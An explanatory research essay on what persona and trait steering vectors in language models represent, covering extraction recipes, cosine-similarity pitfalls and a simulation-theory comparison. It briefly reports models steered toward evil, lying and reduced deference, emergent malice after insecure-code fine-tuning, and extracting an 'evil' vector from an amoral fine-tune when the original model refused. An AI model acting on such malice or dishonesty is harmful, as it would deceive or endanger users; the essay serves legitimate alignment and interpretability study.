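# Do trait steering vectors act on the assistant's own dispositions or on a concept shared between self and others?

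## Trait vectors, the Assistant character and four possible answers

A large language model is a neural network that continues text, and a chatbot is such a model writing one side of a conversation. Researchers have found that traits such as honesty, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and malice correspond to directions in the numbers the network computes as it runs. Adding a trait's direction to those numbers makes the chatbot show more of the trait, and subtracting it makes the chatbot show less. Researchers call this steering, and many hope to use it to keep AI systems honest and harmless. Whether it can do so depends partly on what the directions represent, which is not obvious from their labels.

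In *Persona vectors* (2025), Anthropic researchers computed a vector for each of several traits in two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Adding the "evil" vector made the model talk about unethical acts, adding the "sycophancy" vector made it flatter, and adding the "hallucination" vector made it invent facts. Zou, Phan and colleagues had done much the same with honesty in *Representation Engineering* (2023). Their model named Mount Everest as the highest mountain, but after they subtracted the honesty vector, it said the highest mountain was in the United States. When the model was told to lie, adding the vector made it name Everest again.

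Four different changes in these models could produce the same transcript. The assistant itself may have become wicked or dishonest. The model may have come to treat whoever is speaking as wicked, including the assistant when it speaks. The vector may have applied the idea of wickedness to everything in the conversation, including the user. Or it may have changed only a habit of answering.

### Directions, projections and steering

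A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a list of thousands of numbers called the residual stream. The network's layers update this list in turn, each adding a result computed from the list and those of earlier tokens. The model then uses the last token's list to compute a probability for every possible next token.

A list of numbers is also a point in a space with one dimension per entry, so we can speak of directions in that space. Suppose *h* is the residual stream at one token and one layer, and *v* is a direction of length 1. The projection of *h* on *v* measures how far *h* lies along *v*, and is calculated by multiplying their matching entries and adding the products. For example, if *h* = (3, 4) and *v* = (1, 0), the projection is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3. Researchers use the projection to gauge the trait. Anthropic found that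 the projection on the "evil" vector rose before an evil reply had begun, which makes it useful as a warning.

Steering changes the list instead of measuring it:

*h′* = *h* + α*v*

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α subtracts the trait vector. With α = 2, the example becomes (5, 4), so the projection rises from 3 to 5 and the other entry stays at 4. The layer and token positions where the vector is added also matter. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) add their vector at a middle layer and at every token position, so it acts on the prompt as well as the reply.

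Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 when they coincide, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so even a modest cosine between two trait vectors can reflect more than chance.

A chat model receives the whole conversation as a single stream of text. The chat template is the set of markers that show which words are the user's, which are the assistant's, and which belong to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. If a model keeps track of who is cruel and who is kind, it must do so from these markers and the text itself.

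### Many characters and one default

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge number of books, articles, code and conversations. The people who wrote these texts disagree with one another, so good prediction requires working out from the opening lines what sort of person is writing. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrates this with a toy encyclopedia written by three types of author. The first type believes a set of propositions A, the second believes a different set B, and the third believes everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles, each by a single author, without author labels. A simple classifier could then recover the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. Setting the initial state to the average for A-type articles made the network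 write A-type propositions 89% of the time.

This is a small-scale version of trait steering, and it has the same ambiguity. Each article has one author and discusses nobody else, so "the author believes A" and "A-beliefs are present in the text" are equivalent, and no measurement on this network could distinguish them. Ordinary text can involve more people, and Andreas argues that models also infer the beliefs and aims of those whom a passage mentions. In one example, the language model GPT-3 continues a story about Pat, who watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum. If Pat is a physicist, Pat predicts the result correctly. If Pat has never seen the demonstration, Pat gets it wrong and the narrator then corrects the mistake, so the model has to keep Pat's beliefs separate from the narrator's within a few lines.

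In the essay *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus compared a pretrained model to the laws of physics, and the characters in its text to the things that happen under those laws. Janus argued that the same laws can produce agents with opposite aims, so it would be a mistake to attribute the aims of any of them to the network. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) applied this idea to chatbots in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They argued that a chatbot maintains a spread of characters consistent with the conversation so far, rather than committing to one at the start, and that the spread narrows as the conversation goes on. They compared this to a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot has supposedly thought of an object. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier replies.

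Developers then narrow the spread deliberately. In post-training they give the model dialogues between a user and an assistant, and adjust the network so that the assistant's turns become more helpful, accurate and harmless. The default character that emerges is the Assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, hold that the Assistant remains a character all the same, something like a person in a story that the model is writing. In its formal version the persona selection model treats each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. If the Assistant answers input *x* with output *y*, personas likely to give that answer gain weight and the others lose it, roughly as in Bayes' rule:

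P(persona | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*y* | *x*, persona) × P(persona)

The account helps explain an otherwise puzzling result, that models trained to write insecure code in reply to innocent requests have expressed a desire to harm people. Someone who adds vulnerabilities to code unasked is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training gives malicious personas more weight. The broad malice does not appear when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, even though the answers are essentially the same.

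If the Assistant comes from the same stock of characters as everyone else, the directions for its traits should be directions for anyone's traits, and there is some evidence that they are. The same account lists internal features (components that researchers isolate from a model's activity) that respond both to the Assistant and to people in stories. One responds both when Claude Opus 4.5 withholds information it has and when fictional characters conceal their thoughts. To compare whole characters, Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 roles, averaged the activity for each role, and searched for the main ways in which the averages differed. The leading dimension ran from figures such as bards and ghosts to figures such as reviewers and consultants. The default Assistant was at the consultants' end, within 3% of the full range from the extreme, and nearer the middle on the other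 dimensions. When the researchers added the Assistant's direction to models that had only been through pretraining, completions of "My job is to" shifted towards therapists and consultants, which suggests that the Assistant inherits much from helpful human types.

Marks and colleagues acknowledge that a small share of features, under 1% in one study, exist only after post-training, and that these often concern refusal or questions about the model's own emotions. They add that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret, which would make their theory look better supported than it is. The few new features still matter because refusal is one of the behaviours that people most want to steer.

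The Assistant may also have a special status among the characters. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct various personas and asked each whether it had written a given summary. For distinctive personas such as the pirate and the dragon, G. could predict the answer well from how much less surprising the text was to that persona than to the Assistant. G. also tried 22 other characters as the baseline, and none predicted the answers as consistently well. This is correlational evidence from one model, but it suggests that the Assistant can serve as a point of reference even while the model plays another character.

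### One agent behind the characters?

A rival picture puts a single agent behind all the characters. This agent is often depicted as a shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, which wears the Assistant as a mask and pursues its own goals. Marks and colleagues place this view at one end of a scale. At the other end, the model is like an operating system on which characters run, and it has no aims at all. Between them are a "router", a simple mechanism that picks which character to play, and an "actor", another human-like character who plays the Assistant. The difference matters for steering because a vector taken from the Assistant character might leave an agent behind it unchanged.

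Shanahan and colleagues reject the idea of a hidden agent and say it is "role-play all the way down". Later evidence is more mixed. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin toss would choose between a harmless probability problem (heads) and a plan for poisoning a city's water (tails). The message broke off just before the result. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, whereas its pretrained version typically stayed near even odds across variants of the test. So the Assistant's preferences influenced the user's text. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a shared tendency in fiction too. Six models played characters in 40 stories and remained recognisably in character, but the plots all drifted towards flatter, cooler stories that left their tensions unresolved.

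A shared bias does not establish a shared agenda, however, because it could carry over between characters as an actor's mannerisms carry over between roles. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for a shared agenda more directly in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers or directions used to read a property from activations, to predict which tasks a model would choose under different personas. A single agent underlying the personas might have pulled all of these preferences in a common direction, but they found no clear sign of such a pull. Leakage from the Assistant into other characters seems real, but the existence of a hidden agent is still a conjecture.

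### Four readings and what each predicts

On the *general-concept reading*, a trait vector encodes the trait regardless of which agent has it, much as "cruel" means the same thing whether it describes a tyrant or a chatbot. This reading fits the shared features and an odd result from Zou and colleagues' lie detector, which also responded to passages where the model was only considering the consequences of a lie. It does not explain why steering makes the Assistant display the trait, since an active concept of cruelty might as easily lead the Assistant to denounce cruelty as to practise it.

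The *speaker-relative reading* closes that gap. On this reading, the vector encodes "the one now speaking has this trait", so the speaker's next words express the trait. Gilg and colleagues found something similar for preferences. Their probe, trained on the Assistant, scored harmless tasks above harmful ones, but the order reversed when the model played an evil character. Adding the same direction made the evil character more evil but produced no measurable evil in the Assistant. The direction seems to represent the preferences of whichever character the model is playing.

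According to the *Assistant-specific reading*, the vector encodes a disposition of the Assistant and of no other character. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) hypothesise in *Where is the Mind?* that trait vectors are "gateway features", single directions that shape behaviour in most if not all contexts, which would count against this reading. But Gilg and colleagues also found evidence for it in a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, where probes trained on the Assistant and on a version fine-tuned into a sadist barely transferred to each other.

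The *response-policy reading* is that the vector encodes a way of responding, such as refusing, agreeing or pressing ahead, rather than a trait. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) provides some evidence for this. Its five vectors had different labels, including autonomy, persistence and deference, but all of them mainly made the model act more on its own. Even the "deference" vector cut the share of tool calls used to ask the user a question from 78% to 16%.

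Two kinds of test can separate the readings. One measures the projection while somebody other than the Assistant shows the trait. The other adds the vector while the model judges a third party. For a vector labelled "cruel", the predictions are these:

| Reading | Projection when the user or a fictional villain is cruel | Adding the vector while the model judges a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| General-concept | Rises for anyone's cruelty, in speech or in description | The model rates the stranger as crueller |
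| Speaker-relative | Rises during the cruel party's own words and falls when a kind party speaks | The verdict becomes one that a cruel judge would give |
| Assistant-specific | Stays flat | The Assistant judges cruelly; a judge whom the model merely plays changes little |
| Response-policy | Moves only if the words call for the response in question | The manner of the answer changes, whoever the stranger is |

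A changed verdict in the right-hand column does not by itself establish the general-concept reading, because a cruel judge may see cruelty everywhere or excuse it. Adding the vector only at the user's tokens is a clearer test. If the vector encodes a trait of the current speaker, the Assistant should become wary of the user, as it would of a cruel person, and not become cruel itself.

The middle column can mislead in a similar way. In ordinary replies the Assistant is the present speaker, so the speaker-relative and Assistant-specific readings lead to the same prediction. The role swap test distinguishes them by placing the same cruel sentence in the user's turn and then in the assistant's. It does not distinguish the general concept from the speaker's trait, since the projection should rise in both positions on either view. Distinguishing those two requires a kind narrator describing a cruel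 act.

Nor do the readings exclude one another. In a typical set of examples the Assistant is speaking, it has the trait, the trait is what the text is about, and the answers share a manner. An average over such examples may yield a sum:

*v* = *v*(concept) + *v*(speaker) + *v*(Assistant) + *v*(policy)

Steering then adds all four parts at once, in proportions that may differ between traits, layers and models. The part that makes a vector good at detecting a trait may not be the part that changes behaviour. In an extreme case, Zou and colleagues compared several ways of finding a direction for how good or bad a situation is, and the direction that classified situations most accurately had little or no effect on what the model wrote.

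## How a trait vector is extracted and what gets mixed into it

Researchers compute a trait vector from two sets of examples, one with the trait and one without. The vector includes every average difference between the sets, even differences that the name they gave it doesn't cover. How they build the sets therefore limits what anyone can conclude from it.

### The persona vector pipeline

Anthropic's method, which many later papers follow, needs only a trait and a plain-language description of it. A language model writes the prompts, and the rest runs automatically. *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) applies the method to altruism in the open model Qwen 2.5-7B, and its version illustrates each step.

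Sun and Zhang describe altruistic answers as ones that stress helping other people, often to the speaker's disadvantage and without expecting anything back. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 moral dilemmas for them, on matters such as charity and helping coworkers. They put each of ten short instructions before every dilemma, five asking for altruistic answers and five for the opposite, which gave 500 prompts. Qwen answered the prompts, and GPT-4.1-mini scored every answer for altruism from 0 to 100. Sun and Zhang kept a pair of answers only if the one given under the altruistic instruction scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50.

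They then ran the answers through Qwen again, recorded the residual stream at every layer, and averaged it over all the tokens of each answer. If *h̄* is that average for one answer, the trait vector at a given layer is a difference in means:

*v* = (mean of *h̄* over answers with the trait) − (mean of *h̄* over answers without it)

This yields one vector per layer. Sun and Zhang used the one from layer 20 of 28, where the effects were stable and easy to interpret.

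A trait vector depends on how someone defines the opposite of the trait, because the second set of answers usually comes from a model told to show that opposite. One negative prompt in *Neural Transparency* (2025) told the model to respond with detachment, keep to the facts and dismiss the person's emotional state as irrelevant. A vector built on that prompt would include a cold manner and a preference for facts as well as a lack of care. The opposite may also be no different from the model's normal behaviour. Sun and Zhang found that selfish instructions produced much the same scores and projections as no instruction, so their vector may run from ordinary answers to altruistic ones, with selfishness in some other direction.

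Both sets use the same questions, so the topics largely cancel in the subtraction. Using several phrasings of each instruction keeps any one wording from dominating. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, combined 20 questions with 5 phrasings, for 100 answers per persona. Which model writes the instructions seems to matter little. *PERSONA* (2026) used models of different families and sizes to write them, and the vectors remained effective. But all of those models still wrote instructions to have the trait and instructions to lack it.

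The judge is needed because a model may refuse to be evil, and its refusal would otherwise be counted among the evil examples. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-20b refused to produce any evil answers when the system prompt contained the word "evil". This left one of the two sets empty, so the vector could not be computed by subtraction. The researchers instead extracted it from an existing version of the model that had been fine-tuned to be amoral. Adding this vector still changed the original Assistant's behavior, bringing its average evil score to about 62 out of 100 at the best setting.

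Averaging over tokens removes much of the unrelated activity. Lu and colleagues found that the dimensions separating their characters accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activity across ordinary replies; the rest probably reflected content and syntax. *Persona Matters* (2026) lists three options for which tokens to use: all the prompt tokens, all the response tokens, or only the last prompt token. At the last prompt token, the model has not yet written any of its answer, so the vector cannot contain the effect of evil words in the answer, but it can still contain the effect of having just read an instruction to be evil. Averages over the response, which *Persona Matters* and most of the other studies use, can contain both effects.

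The best layer varies, but for Zeng and colleagues it was most often layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b. Researchers commonly pick the layer where steering works best. This is sensible if the aim is control, but it is a less neutral way to find out what a vector represents, because it favours whichever components change the answers most.

### Two earlier recipes

Contrastive activation addition dispenses with the instruction. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, began with multiple-choice questions that have two answers, one showing a behaviour and the other its opposite. One question tests corrigibility, a willingness to let people correct or change the model. It proposes to make the model use more slang and asks whether it consents, with A for yes and B for no. The researchers made two copies of each question,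 added "A" to one and "B" to the other, and recorded the residual stream at the letter. The vector is the average difference over the whole set *D*:

*v* = (1/|*D*|) Σ [*a*(*p*, *c*⁺) − *a*(*p*, *c*⁻)]

Here *p* is a question, *c*⁺ is the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, *c*⁻ is the other letter, and *a* is the activation at that letter. The two copies differ by a single token, so the wording of the question cancels. The letter also cancels if A and B show the behaviour about equally often.

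When Panickssery and colleagues plotted the activations in two dimensions, the points always separated by answer letter. From about a third of the way through the network, they also separated by behaviour. For refusal in the smaller Llama 2 model, this second separation appeared abruptly between layers 9 and 10, and steering worked best around layer 13. The vectors also changed free-form answers, so they contain more than a preference for a letter. Adding the sycophancy vector made the model praise a plan to eat only dessert at every meal, and subtracting it made the model object. However, what the vectors contain may not amount to a trait. If many of the corrigible answers in a set are "yes", for example, a general habit of agreeing could end up in the corrigibility vector.

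To extract an honesty vector, Zou and colleagues keep a true statement constant and change the character who makes it. The user's turn asks the model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world, and the assistant's turn contains the statement. The researchers cut the statement off after each token, record the residual stream at that point under both instructions, and subtract one recording from the other. They reverse the sign of every other difference, so that whatever the differences have in common becomes the main axis of variation, and then use principal component analysis to find that axis.

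Zou and colleagues use another template for what they call concepts. They give the model a passage, ask it to consider how much of the concept the passage contains, and record its activity just before the answer. They tried both kinds of template on morality. The concept template was useful for monitoring the model's judgments of scenarios, but asking the model to pretend to be a moral or immoral person worked better for tracking its inclination to act immorally. Although both templates were applied to morality, the first draws on a judgment about a passage and the second on a tendency of the speaker.

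### What varies together

The recipes control for different things:

| Recipe | Instruction | Words of the answer | Who has the trait | Manner of answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona vectors | Differs | Differ | The Assistant, or a role it takes on | Differs |
| Contrastive activation addition | Same | Differ by one letter | The Assistant, through its choice | Differs if one option agrees or refuses |
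| Honesty recipe | Differs | Same | A person the model pretends to be | Same |

The honesty recipe controls wording most tightly because the honest and "dishonest" sets use identical sentences, so wording cannot explain a difference between them. But nobody in the examples lies. The "dishonest" set consists of true statements from someone the prompt calls dishonest, so the direction may reflect the instruction or the role more than the act of deceiving.

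In the persona vector pipeline, every example in one set has evil content, an evil speaker and a hostile manner, while every example in the other set has none of these. Subtracting one set from the other therefore gives the sum of the four possible parts of a trait vector. Collecting a thousand more answers would reduce the noise but would not separate the parts.

We therefore cannot tell from the contrast alone which of the four readings is correct. Successful steering shows only that at least one ingredient of the vector affects behaviour, so it does not settle the question either. Zeng and colleagues caution that a vector that works may not be the only or the complete representation of its trait.

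Carefully matching the two texts in each pair keeps some unrelated differences out of the trait vector. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses 200 pairs of sentences for each personality trait, and the two sentences in a pair are alike in length, topic and grammatical structure. A formality pair in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) is less closely matched. One prompt asks for a professional email summarising quarterly performance and the other for a text to a friend about how the quarter went, so they differ in medium, audience and probably length as well as formality. But even perfectly matched wording can't separate a trait from whoever has it if the same person or assistant has it in every pair.

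A trait vector can also include how much the speaker resembles the default Assistant, which is harder to remove by matching. Lu and colleagues repeated their analysis of characters, this time using 240 traits, and again found one leading dimension. It ran from traits one would expect of the Assistant, such as calm and conscientiousness, to traits that training discourages, such as flippancy and bitterness. A vector for bitterness therefore probably includes some general departure from the Assistant, which vectors for quite different faults would share.

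Moskvoretskii and colleagues attributed the trait to a fictional character instead of the Assistant because they wanted vectors from OLMo-3-7B at stages of pretraining when it could not yet follow a system prompt. They described a character called Alex who intends to cause harm, and asked what Alex would do on finding a neighbour's wallet. The resulting vectors still steered the finished chat model towards the trait. Neither the examples nor the model that processed them involved a trained Assistant, so the effect cannot depend on a direction that belongs to the Assistant alone. This result fits the general-concept reading best, but it is also compatible with the speaker-relative reading if a model that continues a story about a villain starts to treat the narrator as villainous too.

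### Shared and separate parts

A small example shows how a vector can be partly general and partly tied to an owner. Let *g*, *a* and *b* be three perpendicular directions of length 1. Say that *g* is the trait in general, *a* is something present only when the trait is the Assistant's own, and *b* is something present only when the trait is another's. Suppose that extraction gives

*v*(own) = 3*g* + 4*a*

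*v*(other) = 3*g* + 4*b*

Each vector has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. Their cosine similarity is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by both lengths. Only *g* appears in both vectors, so the similarity is (3 × 3)/(5 × 5) = 9/25 = 0.36.

Subtracting one vector from the other gives 4*a* − 4*b*. This removes the shared part, so the difference helps tell whose trait it is but can't be used to find the trait in general. Averaging the vectors gives 3*g* + 2*a* + 2*b*, which has length √17, or about 4.12. Its cosine with *g* is 3/4.12, or about 0.73, compared with 0.6 for either original, so the average is closer to the general trait but doesn't match it. Including more owners brings the average closer, and with ten, each with a separate part of its own, the cosine is about 0.92.

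With the same numbers, the projection on the direction of *v*(own) is 5 if the Assistant's own trait is active and 9/5 = 1.8 if only the other party's trait is active. A monitor built on *v*(own) would therefore respond weakly to somebody else's cruelty, and whether that raised an alarm would depend on its threshold.

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, applied a decomposition of this kind to real vectors. They built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and one for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. Each came from the contrast between an instruction to use the framework and a neutral request for a decision with reasons. That contrast varies two things, namely whether the prompt asks for a framework at all and which framework it asks for. Any two vectors can be written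 as

*v*(K) = *s* + *d* and *v*(U) = *s* − *d*

where *s* is half their sum and *d* is half their difference. In three open models *d* made up only 5% to 8% of each vector's squared length. For vectors of equal length that share is (1 − cosine)/2, so it corresponds to a cosine of roughly 0.84 to 0.90.

The vectors for rival ethical frameworks had similar effects on the model's answers, consistent with their geometry. When Xu and Sun prompted the model to use one framework, its answers used more of that framework and less of its rival. When they added the vectors instead, the scores for both frameworks rose or fell together, and the two vectors' effects differed by at most a few hundredths of a point on a scale from 0 to 1. At the larger of the two strengths in the main test, between a twentieth and a third of the matched answers were identical word for word. The label on each of these vectors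 therefore describes only a small part of it. The method can separate some rivals, though, since vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone had much less in common and pushed answers in different directions.

Xu and Sun's control is easy to apply to traits. A random vector is a weak comparison for a "cruelty" vector, because almost any vector built from role instructions would outperform it. Vectors built in the same way for rudeness, pessimism, or another person's cruelty are much harder comparisons.

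### Why a cosine can mislead

A vector for the Assistant's trait and one for somebody else's can have a low cosine even if the model doesn't represent the two traits separately. In the example above, the cosine is only 0.36, yet both vectors contain the same amount of *g*. If later layers respond to *g* and ignore *a* and *b*, the two vectors will steer equally well.

A cosine of zero would not show that the vectors have no shared part, either. Suppose the Assistant's examples use "I" and the other party's use "you", and that this adds 3*p* to one vector and −3*p* to the other, where *p* is perpendicular to the rest. The *p* terms then contribute −9 to the dot product, which cancels the 9 from *g*, so the cosine is zero even though the shared part is unchanged. Real vectors can also have a low cosine but similar effects. The earliest vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract,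 after about 0.22% of pretraining, had a cosine of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, but they still steered the finished chat model.

A high cosine can overstate how much two traits have in common. Suppose *a*, *b* and *t* are perpendicular unit vectors, and *t* comes from an instruction that both sets of examples share. Adding 8*t* to both 4*a* and 4*b* raises their cosine from 0 to 64/80 = 0.8. Xu and Sun found evidence of this effect. The part that their two vectors shared aligned more with the effect of an instruction to apply some unnamed ethical framework than with the effect of an irrelevant paragraph about as long as the definitions.

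The existence of *s* also does not show that there is a shared concept, because half the sum of two vectors is almost never zero, even when they are unrelated. To interpret *s*, researchers have to show that it matches something they measured independently or has the predicted effect on behaviour.

### Whose trait, and on whose tokens

Separating the trait from its owner takes conversations in which the Assistant's character and the user's vary independently: both cruel, both kind, or one of each. Researchers can then extract a vector for each party's cruelty while holding the other party's character constant, and they can do so at either party's tokens. This gives a 2×2 design with four vectors:

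| | At the Assistant's tokens | At the user's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The Assistant has the trait | *v*(A, A): present speaker's trait | *v*(A, U): other speaker's trait |
| The user has the trait | *v*(U, A): other speaker's trait | *v*(U, U): present speaker's trait |

The standard pipeline produces only *v*(A, A). If that vector resembles *v*(U, U), the model may be using one direction for whoever is speaking. If it resembles *v*(A, U), the model may have a direction for the Assistant's character that stays in use while the user talks. The comparison with *v*(U, A) is the most demanding, because it changes both the trait's owner and whether that owner is speaking. Of the four readings, only the general concept predicts that *v*(A, A) will strongly resemble *v*(U, A), provided the resemblance doesn't come from shared wording.

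In the worked example, *v*(own) and *v*(other) both come from the Assistant's tokens, so *a* could stand for "the Assistant's" or for "the present speaker's". The other column resolves this. If *v*(U, U) comes out as 3*g* + 4*a*, then *a* goes with speaking, and if *v*(A, U) does, then *a* goes with the Assistant. Two sums make the same comparison when the vectors are noisy:

Assistant part: ¼[*v*(A, A) + *v*(A, U) − *v*(U, A) − *v*(U, U)]

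Speaker part: ¼[*v*(A, A) + *v*(U, U) − *v*(A, U) − *v*(U, A)]

A vector for a purely general concept gives zero in both. A purely speaker-relative vector gives zero in the first, and a purely Assistant-specific vector gives zero in the second.

The conversations need several turns, because a model reading the user's opening message has no earlier words from the Assistant to judge it by. The choice of tokens matters as much as the choice of whose trait to measure. *Where is the Mind?* illustrates this with one long conversation in which Qwen 3 32B drifts into another persona. Limiting the model's activity along Lu and colleagues' axis held it near the default Assistant, but the limit applied only while the model was writing, and the readings on the user's tokens hardly changed. The paper suggests that the axis describes the user during the user's turns. If so, an average over the whole conversation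 would mix readings of the user with readings of the Assistant.

Sun and Zhang extracted one vector for the model's own altruism and another for its expectation that a second player will be altruistic, both from the model's own answers, and found the two partially distinct. But the tasks also differed. The model decides what to give in one and predicts what it will receive in the other, so some of the separation may reflect the difference between deciding and predicting rather than between self and other.

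Grammar can get mixed into a vector in the same way. *The Pain Axis* (2026) reports a direction that responds more to harm aimed at the model than to a user's suffering. The harmful messages said "you" and the suffering users said "I", so the pronouns might have caused the difference. As a check, the researchers had the user direct the same insults and criticisms at themselves. The response fell in 22 to 24 of 25 models, depending on the type of message, and lost about half of its rise above neutral messages. The response therefore depends on more than the abusive content, but redirecting an insult also changes "you" to "I", so this check alone can't tell whether the target or the pronoun caused the drop. Third-person reports of the same insults, some about the model and some about the user, would avoid this problem by keeping the pronouns the same.

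The 2×2 design also leaves the response-policy reading partly untested. The model chooses how to respond only in its own turns, so a policy that accompanies the Assistant's cruelty would enter *v*(A, A) and none of the other three vectors. It would then appear in both sums and look partly like an effect of the Assistant and partly like an effect of the speaker. Varying the manner of response separately from the trait would address this, with both the cruel and the kind examples including refusals and agreement.

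## Simulation theory and the evidence from brain imaging

People also have to represent both their own traits and feelings and those of others. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about whether we understand others by using our own minds as a model. Neuroscientists have looked for brain activity common to feeling pain and watching someone else in pain. This work shows how easily researchers can mistake two representations for one and which experiments guard against the mistake, though it doesn't show how a language model works.

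### Using one's own mind as a model

Simulation theory is the view that we work out what other people think, feel and will do by running our own mental processes on pretend inputs. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed it independently in 1986, and Alvin Goldman became an influential defender in 1989. If Frank is standing outside a café and wants a beer, you predict what he will do by imagining that you want a beer and believe the café sells it, deciding what to do on that basis, and attributing the decision to Frank. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), which describes your decision-making as running "off-line" because you don't act on the decision it produces. You don't need general knowledge of what makes people act, because you use your own decision-making instead.

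Simulation theorists disagree about what makes one mental state a simulation of another. Goldman at first emphasised resemblance. If Lisa is looking at a banana and you picture one, your image simulates her experience because it resembles it, and because resembling visual experience is part of what mental images are for. Susan Hurley objected that a resemblance can arise in the wrong way. Somebody with expert knowledge of vision might calculate what Lisa sees and end up with the same image, and that would be theorising. Hurley therefore required reuse, meaning that the copy must come from the same kind of mechanism that produces the original. Goldman replied that reuse isn't enough either, because picturing the Golden Gate Bridge reuses your visual system without simulating anything about Lisa's banana. The encyclopedia's working definition combines the two conditions:

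*M*\* simulates *M* if *M*\* resembles *M* and comes from reusing the kind of mechanism whose ordinary use produces *M*.

The two conditions call for different evidence, in a brain or in a network. A cosine similarity between a vector for the Assistant's cruelty and one for a user's cruelty measures resemblance but can't establish reuse. Heal's thought experiment helps explain why. It involves a mind with two decision-making mechanisms that follow exactly the same logic, one working on real beliefs and desires and the other on imagined ones. Their outputs would match in every case, so comparing outputs couldn't distinguish them from a single mechanism. Damaging one mechanism could reveal that there are two, because the other would keep working.

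Brain damage sometimes provides that test. Patients with left neglect fail to notice the left half of what is in front of them and also leave out the left half of scenes they imagine. Simulation theorists cite this as evidence that imagining reuses the visual system. It is better evidence than a brain scan showing activity in the same place during seeing and imagining, because one injury has changed both abilities.

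Simulation can be automatic. In 1998, Vittorio Gallese and Goldman linked the theory to mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it. Goldman's *Simulating Minds* (2006) distinguishes this automatic mirroring from high-level simulation, in which we choose to imagine another person's situation. Most of the research on pain concerns something closer to mirroring, whereas judging whether a stranger is honest probably takes more imagination or reasoning.

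### Theories, errors and knowledge of oneself

The main rival to simulation theory is theory-theory, which holds that people have a largely unspoken theory of psychology. One of its generalisations is that people look for what they want where they believe it to be, and we apply such generalisations to others much as we apply rough rules about the weather. This takes a large stock of information about people, whereas simulation relies on a process and needs little of it. Some researchers now combine the two theories. The psychologist Josef Perner, an early critic of simulation theory, came to defend a hybrid.

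*Against Simulation* (Saxe, 2005) makes an influential case against the view that we predict other people by simulating them with our own minds. If we did, any bias that affects others in a situation should also affect us when we imagine being in it, so our predictions should reflect that bias. Yet people make systematic mistakes about one another, such as overestimating how much self-interest drives other people's opinions. A simulation theorist can reply that people may have imagined the situation wrongly. Saxe answers that many of the mistakes look like products of a false theory of how minds work. For example, young children often expect someone who lacks a piece of information to get the answer wrong, whereas a child who simulated being ignorant would expect that person to guess.

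The argument suggests a test for language models. If a model predicts other agents using the machinery that produces the Assistant's own choices, its predictions should contain the Assistant's biases, whereas if it uses a separate theory, they should contain that theory's biases. But language models learn from text in which people both act and describe how they think others act. A model could therefore have learned both the behaviour and the folk theory, and it may use either, depending on how the question is worded.

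Peter Carruthers disputes the idea that we know our own minds directly. In *How We Know Our Own Minds* (2009) he argues that the ability to read minds evolved for understanding other people, and that we know our own attitudes by turning it on ourselves, interpreting our behaviour, circumstances and inner speech much as an observer would. Part of his evidence is confabulation, in which people confidently explain a choice with reasons that experimenters know played no part in it, and don't notice that they are guessing.

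In Goldman's version of simulation theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, you must be able to ascribe mental states to yourself before you can ascribe them to others by simulation. In Gordon's version, you take on the other person's role and make decisions within it, without needing to observe your own mental state first.

A language model acquires these abilities in an order that fits Carruthers's and Gordon's accounts better than Goldman's. It learns to predict millions of people during pretraining, before the Assistant exists. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that vectors taken from a fictional character early in pretraining can steer the finished chat model. If one mechanism underlies both the prediction of other people and the Assistant's own dispositions, it developed for prediction and the Assistant reuses it. Simulation theorists worry that a person's own mental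 states affect how they picture others, but in a language model we should worry at least as much that its picture of others affects the self.

Even Carruthers's account fits only loosely. It concerns how people come to know attitudes that they already have. A thirsty person wants water whether or not anybody interprets the behaviour, but the Assistant may have no traits beyond the way the model predicts that it will behave. (This is the simulator account of language models, in which "simulation" means producing a character, whereas in simulation theory it means understanding one.)

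### Where felt and seen pain overlap

Pain is convenient for testing whether people use one representation for self and other. Experimenters can deliver it in measured doses, ask participants how much it hurts, and show them someone else receiving the same stimulus. In 2004 Tania Singer and colleagues scanned 16 women whose partners sat beside the scanner. Each woman and her partner wore electrodes on one hand, and a coloured signal showed who was about to receive a shock and whether it would hurt.

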